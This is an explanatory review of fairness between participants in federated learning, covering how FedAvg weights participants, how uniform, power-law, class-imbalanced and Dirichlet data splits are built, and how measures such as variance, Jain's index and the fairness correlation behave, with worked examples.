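# Fairness between participants in federated learning under uniform, power-law and class-imbalanced data

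## What is federated learning, and why does one model serve its participants unequally?

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stay where they are. Several holders of data, such as phones, hospitals or banks, each train the model on their own records and send only their changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name at Google with phones in mind. What people type and photograph is good training material for keyboards and photo apps, but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, describes a related problem in medicine, where the total number of patients may be large but their records sit in many separate health systems that cannot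 easily pool them.

The participants in federated learning are the holders of the data; papers also call them clients, devices or agents. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, distinguish two settings. In cross-device learning, the participants are phones and other devices, sometimes millions of them, and the person who supplies the data also uses the model. In cross-silo learning, the participants are institutions, and the people affected by the model's decisions are an institution's patients or customers.

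In the ordinary version of either setting, all participants receive the same shared model. Its accuracy can differ considerably between them because each applies it to different data. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that may join to get a model that handles cases it rarely sees, but still needs good results on the patients it treats every day. High average accuracy across all hospitals does not guarantee those results. The differences arise partly from the arithmetic the server uses to combine the participants' work.

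### One round of FedAvg

The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper. It runs in rounds, and a round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
2. Each of these participants trains the model on its own data for a fixed number of epochs, an epoch being one pass through the local dataset. It works in small batches of examples and adjusts the parameters after each batch.
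3. Each participant returns its update, meaning the change in the parameters between the model it received and the model it ended with.
4. The server averages the updates, weighting each by the number of examples its sender holds, and adds the average to the model.

The next round starts from the result. McMahan and colleagues let participants do a lot of training between exchanges because phones have decent processors but slow, intermittent connections.

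Two networks can solve the same task with quite different parameters, and averaging those parameters may produce a network that can't solve it. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did markedly better on the full training set than either network. In FedAvg, all participants start each round from the same model, so averaging their models is reasonable.

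### What the server is minimising

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Write F_k(w) for the average loss of a model with parameters w on the data of participant k. The usual aim of federated learning is then to find the w that minimises

F(w) = Σ_k p_k F_k(w),

where the weights p_k are not negative and add up to one. The usual choice is p_k = n_k/n, the participant's share of all examples, with n_k for its own number of examples and n for the total. Since F_k is already an average over n_k examples, the n_k cancels, and every example counts for exactly 1/n no matter who holds it. Size weighting therefore reproduces the loss that a data centre would minimise if it had all the data in one place. That is a natural target for someone who thinks of the data as one big dataset which happens to lie in pieces.

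This weighting gives each participant influence in proportion to the size of its dataset. That would hardly matter if the examples were distributed among participants at random, because each F_k would then equal F in expectation, and a model that suited the combined data would also suit each participant's data. McMahan and colleagues treat a different situation as typical of federated learning. One person's phone does not hold a representative sample of what everybody types ("non-IID" data), and heavy users generate far more data than light users do ("unbalanced" data). Experimenters simulate these conditions by dividing a benchmark dataset so that participants receive different numbers of examples or different sets of classes, and they compare the results with those from an even split.

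An alternative is to give each of the K participants the same weight, 1/K, whatever its size, as Erraji and colleagues do in their objective. The choice of weights can change which participants get a usable model.

### Two participants and one parameter

For example, two participants, A and B, might share a model with a single parameter w. A holds 900 examples and has the loss w², which is lowest at w = 0. B holds 100 examples and has the loss (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Each could reach a loss of zero alone, but no single w achieves that for both.

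With size weighting, the server minimises 0.9w² + 0.1(w − 1)². The slope of this curve is 2w − 0.2, which is zero at w = 0.1. At that point, A's loss is 0.01 and B's is 0.81, so the weighted mean is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. No other w gives a lower weighted mean, even though this model is nearly useless to B.

With equal weighting the minimum moves to w = 0.5, where both participants have a loss of 0.25. Compared with w = 0.1, the mean loss over all examples rises from 0.09 to 0.25, but the mean over participants falls from 0.41 to 0.25. A claim that fairness lowers average accuracy by some number of points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which average is meant.

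Equal weights give A and B the same loss here because their loss curves have the same shape and the same minimum. If B's data were noisier, so that B's loss could never fall below 0.3, the same w = 0.5 would leave B at 0.55 and A at 0.25. Equal weighting protects a participant whose dataset is small, but it does little for one whose data are unusual. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, warn that a model may favour participants with many examples or, under equal weighting, the most common kinds of participant. For example, if A were split into nine participants with 100 examples each, all with the loss w², every participant would be the same size. The two weighting schemes would then coincide, and the result would again be w = 0.1, with B's loss at 0.81.

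### More data also means more local steps

A large dataset pulls the model towards its owner in two ways. The owner's update gets a larger averaging weight, and the owner also takes more training steps, because every participant trains for a fixed number of epochs. A participant with n_k examples, training for E epochs in batches of size B, takes E·n_k/B steps per round. With one epoch and batches of ten, participant A takes 90 steps and participant B takes 10, so A's update is larger even before the server weights it.

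*Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a participant's effective weight in FedAvg is proportional to p_k multiplied by its number of local steps. Under size weighting, both factors grow with the size of the dataset, so the effective weight grows with the square of that size. *FedShuffle* (Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) derives this result for squared losses like those of A and B, provided that the learning rate (the size of each step) is small. The weights of A and B are then 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and FedAvg settles at about w = 0.012. B's loss rises to 0.976. The mean loss over all examples is 0.098, which is above the minimum FedAvg is meant to reach, because the model is too close to A's optimum.

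How far it misses depends on the learning rate. If each step moves w by 0.05 times the slope, A practically reaches its own optimum within its 90 steps, and most of the later steps change nothing. FedAvg then settles near w = 0.067, between the two values. The squared weighting is best read as the limiting case for small steps.

Influence shifts slightly back toward smaller participants when the server trains with only some participants per round and rescales their weights to add up to one. Horvath and colleagues give an example with three participants, who have one, two and three examples, and a server that picks two of them at random each round. The smallest should have 17% of the influence, matching its share of the examples, but gets 19% on average, while the largest should have 50% and gets 45%.

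Both papers offer corrections for the unequal steps. Wang and colleagues divide each update by the number of steps behind it, in a method called FedNova. Horvath and colleagues instead shrink the steps of participants with more data, and also remove the distortion from sampling. Their method, FedShuffle, reached 59.6% accuracy on a dataset of Shakespeare's text, where FedAvg reached 48.6% and FedNova 43.3%. On the image dataset CIFAR-100 the three were within a percentage point of one another, so the practical stakes seem to vary a lot with the task. (These are the runs without momentum, a common device for smoothing the updates.)

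Such corrections bring FedAvg back to its stated objective, which can still serve participants unequally. In the example, that objective has its minimum at w = 0.1, which leaves B with a loss of 0.81. Changing only the averaging weights is not enough either. Wang and colleagues show that if the server weights everyone equally but participants take different numbers of steps, each participant's effective weight is proportional to its number of steps, again for small learning rates. With 90 steps for A and 10 for B, equal averaging ends at w = 0.1, where size weighting was meant to end. An operator who wants w = 0.5 has to account for both the averaging weights and the numbers of steps.

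### What the participants might be owed

Whether B has a complaint depends on what one thinks the collaboration is for. Researchers have studied two kinds of fairness. Performance fairness means that the shared model is similarly accurate for all participants, while collaborative fairness means that participants who contribute more receive better models.

Banks are used to illustrate the concerns of both small and large participants. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, illustrate performance fairness with a loan-approval model that works well for large banks and poorly for small ones, which they count as an unfair disparity. Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, consider a large bank that may hesitate to train on its best data because smaller competitors could use the resulting model to take some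 of its market. Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, also discuss clinical researchers, whose trial data are slow and expensive to collect. They accept that equal treatment may suit altruistic participants, but argue that self-interested ones will lose the motivation to contribute if everybody gets the same reward.

Li and colleagues, who work on performance fairness, call one model fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across participants. They do not aim for identical accuracy, which they think makes no sense when the data vary so much. Their method, q-FFL, tries to make accuracy more uniform by giving more weight to participants with high losses. They also want to keep average accuracy roughly unchanged, and acknowledge a tension between the two goals.

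Plain FedAvg does not deliver collaborative fairness, because it gives every participant the same model whatever they contribute. A brought nine times as much data as B and ended with a much lower loss, but both hold w = 0.1, and B would do as well with it as A on data like A's. A participant who contributed nothing would also receive this model. To reward contribution in the sense that Lyu and colleagues intend, the server has to hand out models of different quality, which is a bigger departure from FedAvg than a change of weights.

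Fairness has other meanings in this field. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) list seven in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, including some that concern who gets to take part and how long participants wait for payment. Group fairness, which concerns whether a model treats people differently by race, gender or some other protected attribute, is the one most likely to cause confusion. It differs from fairness between participants because a participant is generally not a demographic group. Taik and colleagues note that a single participant may be an entire hospital, and Salazar and colleagues note that one participant may hold data from several groups. Suppose that a model is right for 90% of patients at each of two hospitals. Half the patients at each hospital are women, and at both hospitals the model is right for 95% of the men and 85% of the women. There is no accuracy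 gap between the hospitals, but there is a gap of ten percentage points between men and women. This problem motivates the group fairness method in *GLOCALFAIR* (2024), which faults techniques that even out accuracy between participants for leaving discrimination against demographic groups in place.

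## How are the three data splits built, and how well does each participant do alone?

Papers on collaborative fairness commonly divide a benchmark dataset among simulated participants in one of three ways. In the uniform split (UNI), every participant gets the same amount of data with the same mix of classes. A class is one of the answers a model can choose, such as the digit 7. In the power-law split (POW), a few participants hold most of the data. In the class-imbalance split (CLA), all participants hold the same number of examples but different numbers of classes.

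Lyu and colleagues described the power-law and class-imbalanced splits in 2020, and Xu and Lyu added the uniform split and the abbreviations the same year. Both teams used images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They divided 3,000 images among 5 participants, 6,000 among 10, or 12,000 among 20, an average of 600 each. Lyu and colleagues chose 600 to match Shokri and Shmatikov's *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015), in which participants had so few images that they needed one another's help.

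Both teams also trained a model on each participant's data alone. That model's accuracy on the test images is the participant's standalone accuracy, which both teams treat as an estimate of what the participant contributes.

### The recipes

In the uniform split (UNI), each participant gets 600 randomly chosen images, about 60 of each digit, so any differences between participants are due to chance.

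For POW, the size of the k-th largest dataset is proportional to 1/k^s, where the exponent s sets how unequal the sizes are. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Xu and Lyu give their exponent. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, reuse the split and add only that the sizes vary "superlinearly". Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*, do give a formula. They set s = 1, so that with n examples and K participants, participant k gets

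n_k = n/(kZ), where Z = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

For 6,000 images and 10 participants, Z is about 2.929. The largest participant gets 6,000/2.929, or about 2,049 images, the second gets half as many, the third gets one-third as many, and the tenth gets about 205. The largest has 34% of the data and the top three have 63%. Seven of the ten have fewer than the average of 600 images.

The dataset sizes depend heavily on the exponent. With s = 0.5 they would run from about 1,195 images down to 378, and with s = 2 from about 3,870 down to 39. The 2020 splits may have been milder than 1/k. Under that formula, the largest dataset would grow from 2,049 images with 10 participants to 3,335 with 20, yet the best standalone accuracy did not rise. Xu and Lyu report 92% in both cases, and Lyu and colleagues report 90.9% and 90.6%. This evidence is weak because accuracy also depends on how the models were trained,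 but it is a reason not to assume that POW means the same division in every paper.

For CLA, Lyu and colleagues sort the training images by digit and space the participants' class counts evenly between 1 and 10. With five participants, the counts are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. With ten participants, Yu and colleagues use every count from 1 to 10. Each MNIST participant still has 600 images, so the one with a single class might hold 600 fours, while the one with all ten has around 60 of each digit.

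### Standalone accuracy on the three splits

Xu and Lyu report these standalone accuracies. Each cell gives the mean over participants in per cent, with the best participant in brackets.

| Dataset | Participants | UNI | POW | CLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 91 (91) | 87 (94) | 50 (91) |
| MNIST | 10 | 91 (91) | 88 (92) | 53 (92) |
| MNIST | 20 | 91 (91) | 89 (92) | 48 (90) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 44 (46) | 42 (52) | 29 (44) |
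| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46 (47) | 43 (49) | 31 (44) |
| Movie reviews | 5 | – | 47 (56) | – |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 5 | – | 31 (34) | – |

CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and the last two datasets are collections of text. Xu and colleagues report the same standalone figures as Xu and Lyu for the datasets and numbers of participants that both papers use, so these are probably not independent measurements.

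Mean accuracies under CLA are low almost entirely because all participants are tested on the same images, which show all ten digits in roughly equal numbers. Each training image raises the model's score for the correct digit and lowers its scores for the others. If a digit never occurs in the training data, its score only goes down, and the model almost never predicts it. A participant with three digits can therefore classify at most about 30% of the test images correctly.

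In the class-imbalanced split, standalone accuracy depends almost entirely on how many classes a participant holds, at least on MNIST. With five participants, the accuracy ceilings are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100%, which average 52%, and the reported mean is 50%. With ten participants, the ceilings average 55% and the reported mean is 53%. With twenty, the same even spacing, rounded down to whole classes, gives an average ceiling of 50.5%, and the reported mean is 48%.

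The ceilings would disappear if each participant tested its model on data like its own. A participant with only fours would score 100% by answering "four" every time. Yu and colleagues use local test sets for some of their experiments but switch to a common one for CLA, because participants there hold only some of the classes. The common test suits a participant who expects to meet all ten digits later, like the hospital that joins to handle cases it rarely sees. For a participant who will only meet fours, a standalone accuracy of 10% is a poor measure of how useful the model is.

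### Why missing classes cost more than missing examples

With ten participants on MNIST, mean standalone accuracy is 3 points lower under the power-law split (POW) than under the uniform split (UNI) because the participants' datasets differ in size. Under the class-imbalanced split (CLA), it is 38 points lower than under UNI because of missing classes.

Examples of the same digit are largely interchangeable. Under the 1/k formula, the smallest participant has about 20 images of each digit, which is enough to learn the usual shapes, and many of a larger participant's extra images add nothing new. Adding data therefore helps less and less. If Xu and Lyu's sizes were anywhere near that formula, the largest participant had more than three times as many images as a UNI participant and gained one point from the extra images.

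A participant's model can't learn to recognise a digit that is missing from its data, however many images of other digits it has, so each missing digit lowers its accuracy on the common test by about ten points. The CLA participant with all ten classes has the same kind of dataset as every participant in UNI, and the best CLA accuracies on MNIST, 90 to 92%, are about the same as the 91% in UNI.

Dataset size has a somewhat larger effect on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, since a model trained on 600 or even 2,000 photographs can still improve a lot with more. With five participants, the best one reaches 52% under POW and 46% under UNI. The number of classes a participant has matters less than on MNIST, but still more than dataset size. The best CLA participant on CIFAR-10, presumably the one with all ten classes, reaches only 44%. If the others were equally accurate on the classes they have, the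 mean over ten participants would be 0.55 × 44, or about 24%. The reported mean is higher, at 31%. Telling three kinds of object apart is easier than telling ten apart, and a participant with fewer classes also has more examples of each.

Lyu and colleagues also found that size mattered little on the Adult Census dataset, where the task is to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 records by a power law among 5, 10 or 20 participants, and the best standalone accuracy stayed at about 82%.

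### Dirichlet splits

POW varies only the sizes and CLA only the classes, while a Dirichlet split varies both. The Dirichlet distribution generates random shares that add up to one. For each class c, Yu and colleagues make a fresh draw of shares p_{c,1}, …, p_{c,K} and give participant k the fraction p_{c,k} of that class's examples, rounded down. A participant may therefore get a third of the shirts and hardly any shoes. Its total size is the number of examples it receives across all classes.

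A parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. Each share has a mean of 1/K and a variance of

(1/K)(1 − 1/K)/(Kα + 1),

so a smaller α spreads the shares further from the mean. With ten participants and α = 1, a typical share lies about 9 percentage points from the mean of 10%. With α = 0.05 the figure is about 24 points, because most shares are close to zero and a few are very large. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) illustrates the range with plots of the resulting datasets. At α = 0.05 the participants have only two or three classes each, and at α = 5 their classes are more balanced.

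Participants' dataset sizes vary less than their class shares, because a participant's large and small shares partly cancel out. With 6,000 images in ten equal classes and α = 1, the standard deviation of a participant's total is about 170 images, compared with about 540 under the 1/k formula. A Dirichlet split at this setting therefore makes participants differ mainly in their mix of classes, though few lack a class altogether.

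Two teams have published standalone accuracies for such splits with ten participants. One is Yu and colleagues. The other, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *FedSAC*, is a different group from the one behind FedNova. Both report the accuracy of the best participant and not the mean:

| Best standalone accuracy (%) | POW | CLA | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Wang and colleagues | 84.4 | 82.5 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 74.3 |
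| Fashion-MNIST, Yu and colleagues | 84.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | 41.2 | 37.5 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues | 59.1 | 32.6 | 44.2 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| SVHN, Wang and colleagues | 60.0 | 52.1 | 41.4 | 58.1 | 61.1 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, the two teams' results differ by at most half a point for the power-law (POW) split but by almost 18 points for the Dirichlet split with α = 1. On CIFAR-10, as α rises, the best participant does slightly worse in one team's results and better in the other's.

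The teams used different kinds of network, which explains some of this. But α also leaves a lot to chance, because it sets how uneven the shares tend to be, not the exact shares in a given draw. Two experiments with the same α can therefore test a fairness method on quite different participants. A larger α also fills gaps in the best participant's classes but takes away some of its advantage in size.

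### Splits in which the inputs differ too

In all the splits so far, a seven in one participant's data looks like a seven in anyone else's, because both come at random from the same dataset. Real participants may have different handwriting, cameras or patients. This kind of difference in the inputs is called covariate shift, and Yu and colleagues devised a way to simulate it.

The team treats each image as a list of pixel values and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of all the images. Each participant k gets a centre μ + δ_k, where δ_k is a random shift satisfying δ_kᵀΣ⁻¹δ_k = C. A larger C moves the centre further from the mean. Each image gets a weight that falls with its distance from the participant's centre, and the participant draws unaltered images with replacement, in proportion to those weights. In one version every participant draws the same number of images, and in another,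 which the team calls imbalanced covariate shift, the numbers follow the 1/k formula.

In these experiments each participant tests its model on its own kind of data. On Fashion-MNIST, mean standalone accuracy was 86.3% under plain POW, and the best participant reached 88.1%. When the inputs also differed between participants, the mean was 89.2 to 90.0%, depending on C, and the best was about 97%. With differing inputs and equal data sizes, the mean was 92.0% and the best 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, the mean was 45.4% under plain POW, 46.3 to 47.3% when the inputs also differed, and 50.0% with differing inputs and equal sizes.

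Participants do better alone when their data are more unusual, even though the shifted versions use only half of the dataset. The weighting is probably the reason. If the images followed a normal distribution, as the method assumes, these weights would give each participant a distribution with half the original covariance, centred halfway between μ and its own centre. A participant's images would then resemble one another more than those in the full dataset do, making the local test easier. The weighting probably changes the class mix too, since trousers and coats look different. So the simulation makes the inputs differ, but it also seems to make each participant's task easier.

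### How closely the splits resemble real data

Yu and colleagues also used data that were already divided. They treated the 50 US states as participants and trained models on patient records to predict pancreatic cancer. The states hold between 358 records (Wyoming) and 20,040 (California), a ratio of 56 to 1. With 50 participants, the 1/k formula gives a similar ratio, 50 to 1, but distributes the records differently. It would give the largest participant 22% of the records and the second largest 11%, whereas California has 8% and Florida and New York have nearly as many.

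Every state has records from every class, but the share of patients with cancer varies from 23% in Utah to 51% in New Jersey. The states' patients also differ in ways that sample size does not explain. When Yu and colleagues drew random samples of the same sizes from the pooled records, the samples were much closer to the overall distribution than the states' records were. Neither POW nor CLA contains such differences.

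Mean standalone accuracy across the states was 70.4%, and the best state reached 76.3%. These figures come from local tests, so they partly reflect how common cancer is in each state's records. A model that always predicted "no cancer" would be right for about 77% of patients in Utah and 49% in New Jersey. This is a milder form of the problem with the participant who has only fours.

Some handwriting datasets record who wrote each character, so they can be split by real writer as well as artificially by label. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) compares these two splits on handwritten digits. The artificial participants differed more in their classes than the real writers did, but the accuracy gap between participants who had taken part in training and newcomers who had not was much smaller in the artificial split. This is because an artificial newcomer's digits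 come from the same pool as everyone else's, without the unfamiliar handwriting that a real newcomer brings.

Artificial splits based on the inputs can make participants differ more than real ones do. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) compares one such method with the natural divisions of three datasets. For handwriting from 3,550 people and pictures of objects from four sources, inputs differed considerably more between the artificial participants than between the real ones. For skin lesion images from six participants, the artificial division again separated the inputs more, but the classes differed more in the natural division.

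*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) recommends splits by label for studying specific, extreme differences between participants. It rates Dirichlet-type splits as more realistic but warns that they still assume all participants' data come from the same random process. POW and CLA seem useful for the same purpose as splits by label. Each isolates a single cause, so an experimenter who sees one participant fall behind knows whether dataset size or class imbalance is responsible. In real data, the causes tend to occur together. A small clinic, for example, may also have older scanners and no cases of some diagnoses. A recent review, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), advises researchers to use natural divisions first wherever they exist and to add a Dirichlet split with a stated α as a controlled comparison. It also asks them to publish measurements of how much the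 participants' data differ, which would settle questions like the missing exponent in the 2020 papers.

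## How is fairness between participants measured?

A fairness measure summarizes the accuracies of all participants in a single number. Measures of performance fairness mostly describe how much these accuracies vary. The usual measure of collaborative fairness also uses an estimate of each participant's contribution, which it compares with the accuracy of the model that participant receives.

Suppose five participants have standalone accuracies of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, roughly what they would reach on MNIST with training data from one, three, five, seven and nine digit classes. After collaborating, they receive models with accuracies of 74, 80, 86, 90 and 95%. Here s_k is the standalone accuracy of participant k, a_k is the accuracy of the model it receives, ā is the mean of the a_k, and K is the number of participants.

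### Spread and the worst-served participants

The variance of accuracy is

Var = (1/K) Σ_k (a_k − ā)²,

and the standard deviation is its square root. In the example the mean is 85%, the differences from it are −11, −5, 1, 5 and 10 points, and the variance is 272/5 = 54.4. The standard deviation is 7.4 points.

Li and colleagues use the variance as their main measure of uniformity, and *Entropy-driven Fair and Effective Federated Learning* (2023) describes it as the most widely used measure of performance fairness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FedMABA*, define one model as fairer than another if its variance across participants is lower. The standard deviation is easier to read because it is in percentage points, but it makes improvements look smaller, since halving the variance lowers the standard deviation by only 29%. Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K, which would give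 a variance of 68 in the example, but the choice hardly matters with a hundred participants.

Other measures use only the extremes. The worst-participant accuracy is the smallest a_k, here 74%, and the best-to-worst gap is the largest a_k minus the smallest, here 21 points. One unusual participant can determine both. Worst-10% accuracy is steadier because it averages the lowest tenth of participants' accuracies. That tenth is ten participants out of 100, but it would be only one or two in the 5-, 10- and 20-participant experiments common in work on collaborative fairness.

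### Jain's index

Jain's index comes from research on computer networks, where users compete for resources such as transmission capacity. Applied to accuracies, it is

J = (Σ_k a_k)² / (K Σ_k a_k²).

The index is 1 if all K participants have the same accuracy and 1/K if only one has an accuracy above zero. *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984) illustrates it with $20 divided among 100 people. If ten of them get $2 each and the others get nothing, the index is 0.1.

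As *Benchmarking Mutual Information-based Loss Functions in Federated Learning* (2025) notes, the index depends on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In those terms, J = 1/(1 + Var/ā²). Raising every accuracy by the same number of points leaves the variance unchanged but raises the index. Halving the five models' accuracies, to between 37 and 47.5%, would leave the index at 0.993 but reduce the variance from 54.4 to 13.6, so the much worse models would seem fairer if judged by variance alone.

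When accuracies are reasonably high, the index stays close to 1. Jain and colleagues prove that if the largest value is R times the smallest, the index is at least 4R/(R + 1)², so for accuracies between 50 and 100% it cannot fall below about 0.89. Small changes in the index can therefore accompany large changes for individual participants. Li and colleagues report the angle between the list of accuracies and a list of equal numbers, and Jain's index is the squared cosine of this angle. On a dataset of vehicle recordings from 23 sensors, their method q-FFL reduced the angle from 11.3 to 4.6 degrees. This corresponds to a rise in the index from 0.96 to 0.99, while worst-10% accuracy rose from 43.0 to 69.9%.

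Jain's index also depends on which measure of performance is used. For two participants with accuracies of 98% and 99%, it is 0.99997 when calculated from the accuracies but 0.9 when calculated from the error rates of 2% and 1%. The variance is the same in both cases. Mukhtiar and colleagues give a version that uses the participants' losses, which isn't comparable with one that uses accuracies. *Federated Fairness Analytics* (2024) uses Jain's index and mentions the Gini coefficient, often used to measure income inequality, as an alternative. It rejects the Gini coefficient because inequality and unfairness are different notions, but this objection seems to apply to Jain's index too.

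### The fairness correlation

None of these measures takes account of contributions. For collaborative fairness, Lyu and colleagues use the Pearson correlation between standalone accuracies and the accuracies of the models received:

r = Σ_k (s_k − s̄)(a_k − ā) / √[Σ_k (s_k − s̄)² · Σ_k (a_k − ā)²],

where s̄ is the mean standalone accuracy. The fairness correlation runs from −1 to 1, and papers often multiply it by 100. It is high if participants who do better alone also receive better models, and if the differences between the models are in proportion to the differences in standalone accuracy.

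Xu and Lyu explain the choice with three participants whose contributions are 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 put them in the right order but give the third participant little for contributing so much more, and the correlation is 0.91. With rewards of 2, 4 and 20, each participant gets twice its contribution, and the correlation is 1.0. This agrees with the intuition that the second set of rewards is fairer. However, rewards of 101, 102 and 110 would also give a correlation of 1.0, even though the third participant's reward would be only 9% larger than the first's. The correlation measures how closely rewards follow a rising straight line when plotted against contributions, regardless of the line's height or steepness.

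Standalone accuracy is a convenient estimate of a participant's contribution. Xu and Lyu point out that it does not depend on the federated method, so the same estimate can be used for every method in a comparison. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) instead measures contribution as the drop in performance when the shared model is retrained without that participant. The two estimates can differ widely. The participant who holds only fours has a standalone accuracy of just 10%, but if nobody else has any fours, removing that participant lowers the shared model's accuracy by about ten points. Removing a participant who has all ten digits may barely lower it if others hold similar images.

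Mukhtiar and colleagues describe another use of the same coefficient, which is to check estimates of contribution against Shapley values. A participant's Shapley value is the average value it adds over all the orders in which the participants could join. A high correlation here shows that the estimates are accurate, but it is no evidence about which model each participant received.

### Four outcomes for the same participants

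The table applies the measures to four possible outcomes for the five participants with standalone accuracies of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%.

| Outcome | Accuracies received (%) | Mean | Variance | Worst | Gap | Jain's index | Fairness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model for all | 93, 93, 93, 93, 93 | 93 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Graded models | 74, 80, 86, 90, 95 | 85 | 54.4 | 74 | 21 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
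| Everyone worse off than alone | 9, 29, 49, 69, 89 | 49 | 800 | 9 | 80 | 0.750 | 1.0 |
| Nearly the same model | 93.0, 93.1, 93.2, 93.3, 93.4 | 93.2 | 0.02 | 93.0 | 0.4 | 1.000 | 1.0 |

The fairness correlation is perfect even if every participant loses one percentage point of accuracy by taking part. It can also be perfect when the final models differ by only tenths of a point, so that a participant who would reach 10% accuracy alone gets practically the same model as one who would reach 90%. If all the models have the same accuracy, the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero. When the models are nearly identical, the score can depend on a handful of images, since a tenth of a point on MNIST's 10,000 test images is ten images. The correlation is also noisy when there are few participants. If the server assigned models at random to K participants, the correlation would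 average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(K − 1), or 0.5 for five participants and 0.23 for twenty.

The correlation is also undefined when all contributions are equal. Xu and Lyu say that every participant should then get the same reward. In practice, standalone accuracies in a uniform split (UNI) differ slightly by chance, so the correlation can be computed, but it mostly reflects those chance differences.

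Wang and colleagues, who developed FedSAC, object to the correlation for much the same reason. In their example, contributions of 1, 9 and 11 earn rewards of 99, 99.2 and 99.3. The correlation is 0.99, though the first participant gets nearly as much as the others for very little. They keep the correlation but require each reward to lie within bounds:

s_k < a_k < (s_k + a_max)/2,

where a_max is the accuracy of the best model anyone receives. The lower bound rules out the collaboration that leaves everyone worse off, and the upper bound rules out nearly identical models. Taken literally, no set of rewards can satisfy both bounds for the participant with the best model. For that participant a_k equals a_max, so the upper bound would require a_k to be below s_k. The upper bound makes sense only for the others.

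Even then, the bound is demanding. If the best participant gets 95%, the participant with a standalone accuracy of 10% must get less than 52.5%, and the next three must get less than 62.5%, 72.5% and 82.5%. The graded models exceed all four limits. Models within these limits would have a mean accuracy below 73%, compared with 85% for the graded models. The bound rests on a moral and commercial judgement that someone who contributes little should be held to about half the accuracy of the best model.

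Measures of spread have a different weakness because they ignore the level of accuracy. The variance is zero whether every participant gets 93% or 20%. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) reports an example on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. AFL, a method that optimises for the worst-served participants, had the lowest standard deviation in all six settings tested, but its accuracy was only 5.6 to 14.6%, while the best method reached 18.3 to 36.5%. In the setting with the most uneven data and the fewest participants per round, AFL had a standard deviation of 6.7 points and a mean accuracy of 5.6%, against 9.6 points and 9.1% for FedAvg. AFL's worst-10% accuracy was zero. Jain's index, calculated from these averages, ranks FedAvg as fairer, at about 0.47 against 0.41 for AFL. The paper concludes that a low spread is meaningful only alongside a competitive mean, and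 it reports the mean, standard deviation and worst-10% accuracy together.

Reporting the mean does not account for some participants' data being harder than others'. Suppose one hospital's scans are so blurred that no model could exceed 60% accuracy on them, and the shared model achieves 60%. At a second hospital, 99% is possible, but the model achieves 80%. The variance is 100, and the worst-participant accuracy is the first hospital's 60%, although only the second hospital's accuracy could be improved. Lowering the second hospital's accuracy to 60% would reduce the variance to zero without helping anyone. Erraji and colleagues address this with the loss gap, which compares each participant's loss with the lowest loss achievable on its data.

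### Whose data the test uses

Every accuracy in these formulas also depends on the test data. Li and colleagues set aside 10% of each participant's data for testing, so each participant's accuracy is measured on its own kind of data. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026) also uses test data that mirror each participant's training data, with Dirichlet splits.

Papers on collaborative fairness more often use one test set for all participants. Xu and Lyu's low standalone accuracies under the class-imbalance split (CLA) indicate that they do, while Yu and colleagues do so only in some experiments. A single shared model has the same accuracy for every participant on a common test set, so the variance across participants is zero and the fairness correlation is undefined, however differently the model performs on their own data. Lyu and colleagues note this problem and change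 how their baseline methods communicate so that participants end up with slightly different models. Researchers have to test a shared model on data that differ between participants to find out whether it performs equally well for them.

Whether a participant appears to benefit from joining can depend on which test is used. Training alone, the participant with only fours scores 100% on its own data and 10% on the common test. If it joins and the shared model recognises 80% of fours and 93% of all images, its score falls to 80% on its own data but rises to 93% on the common test.

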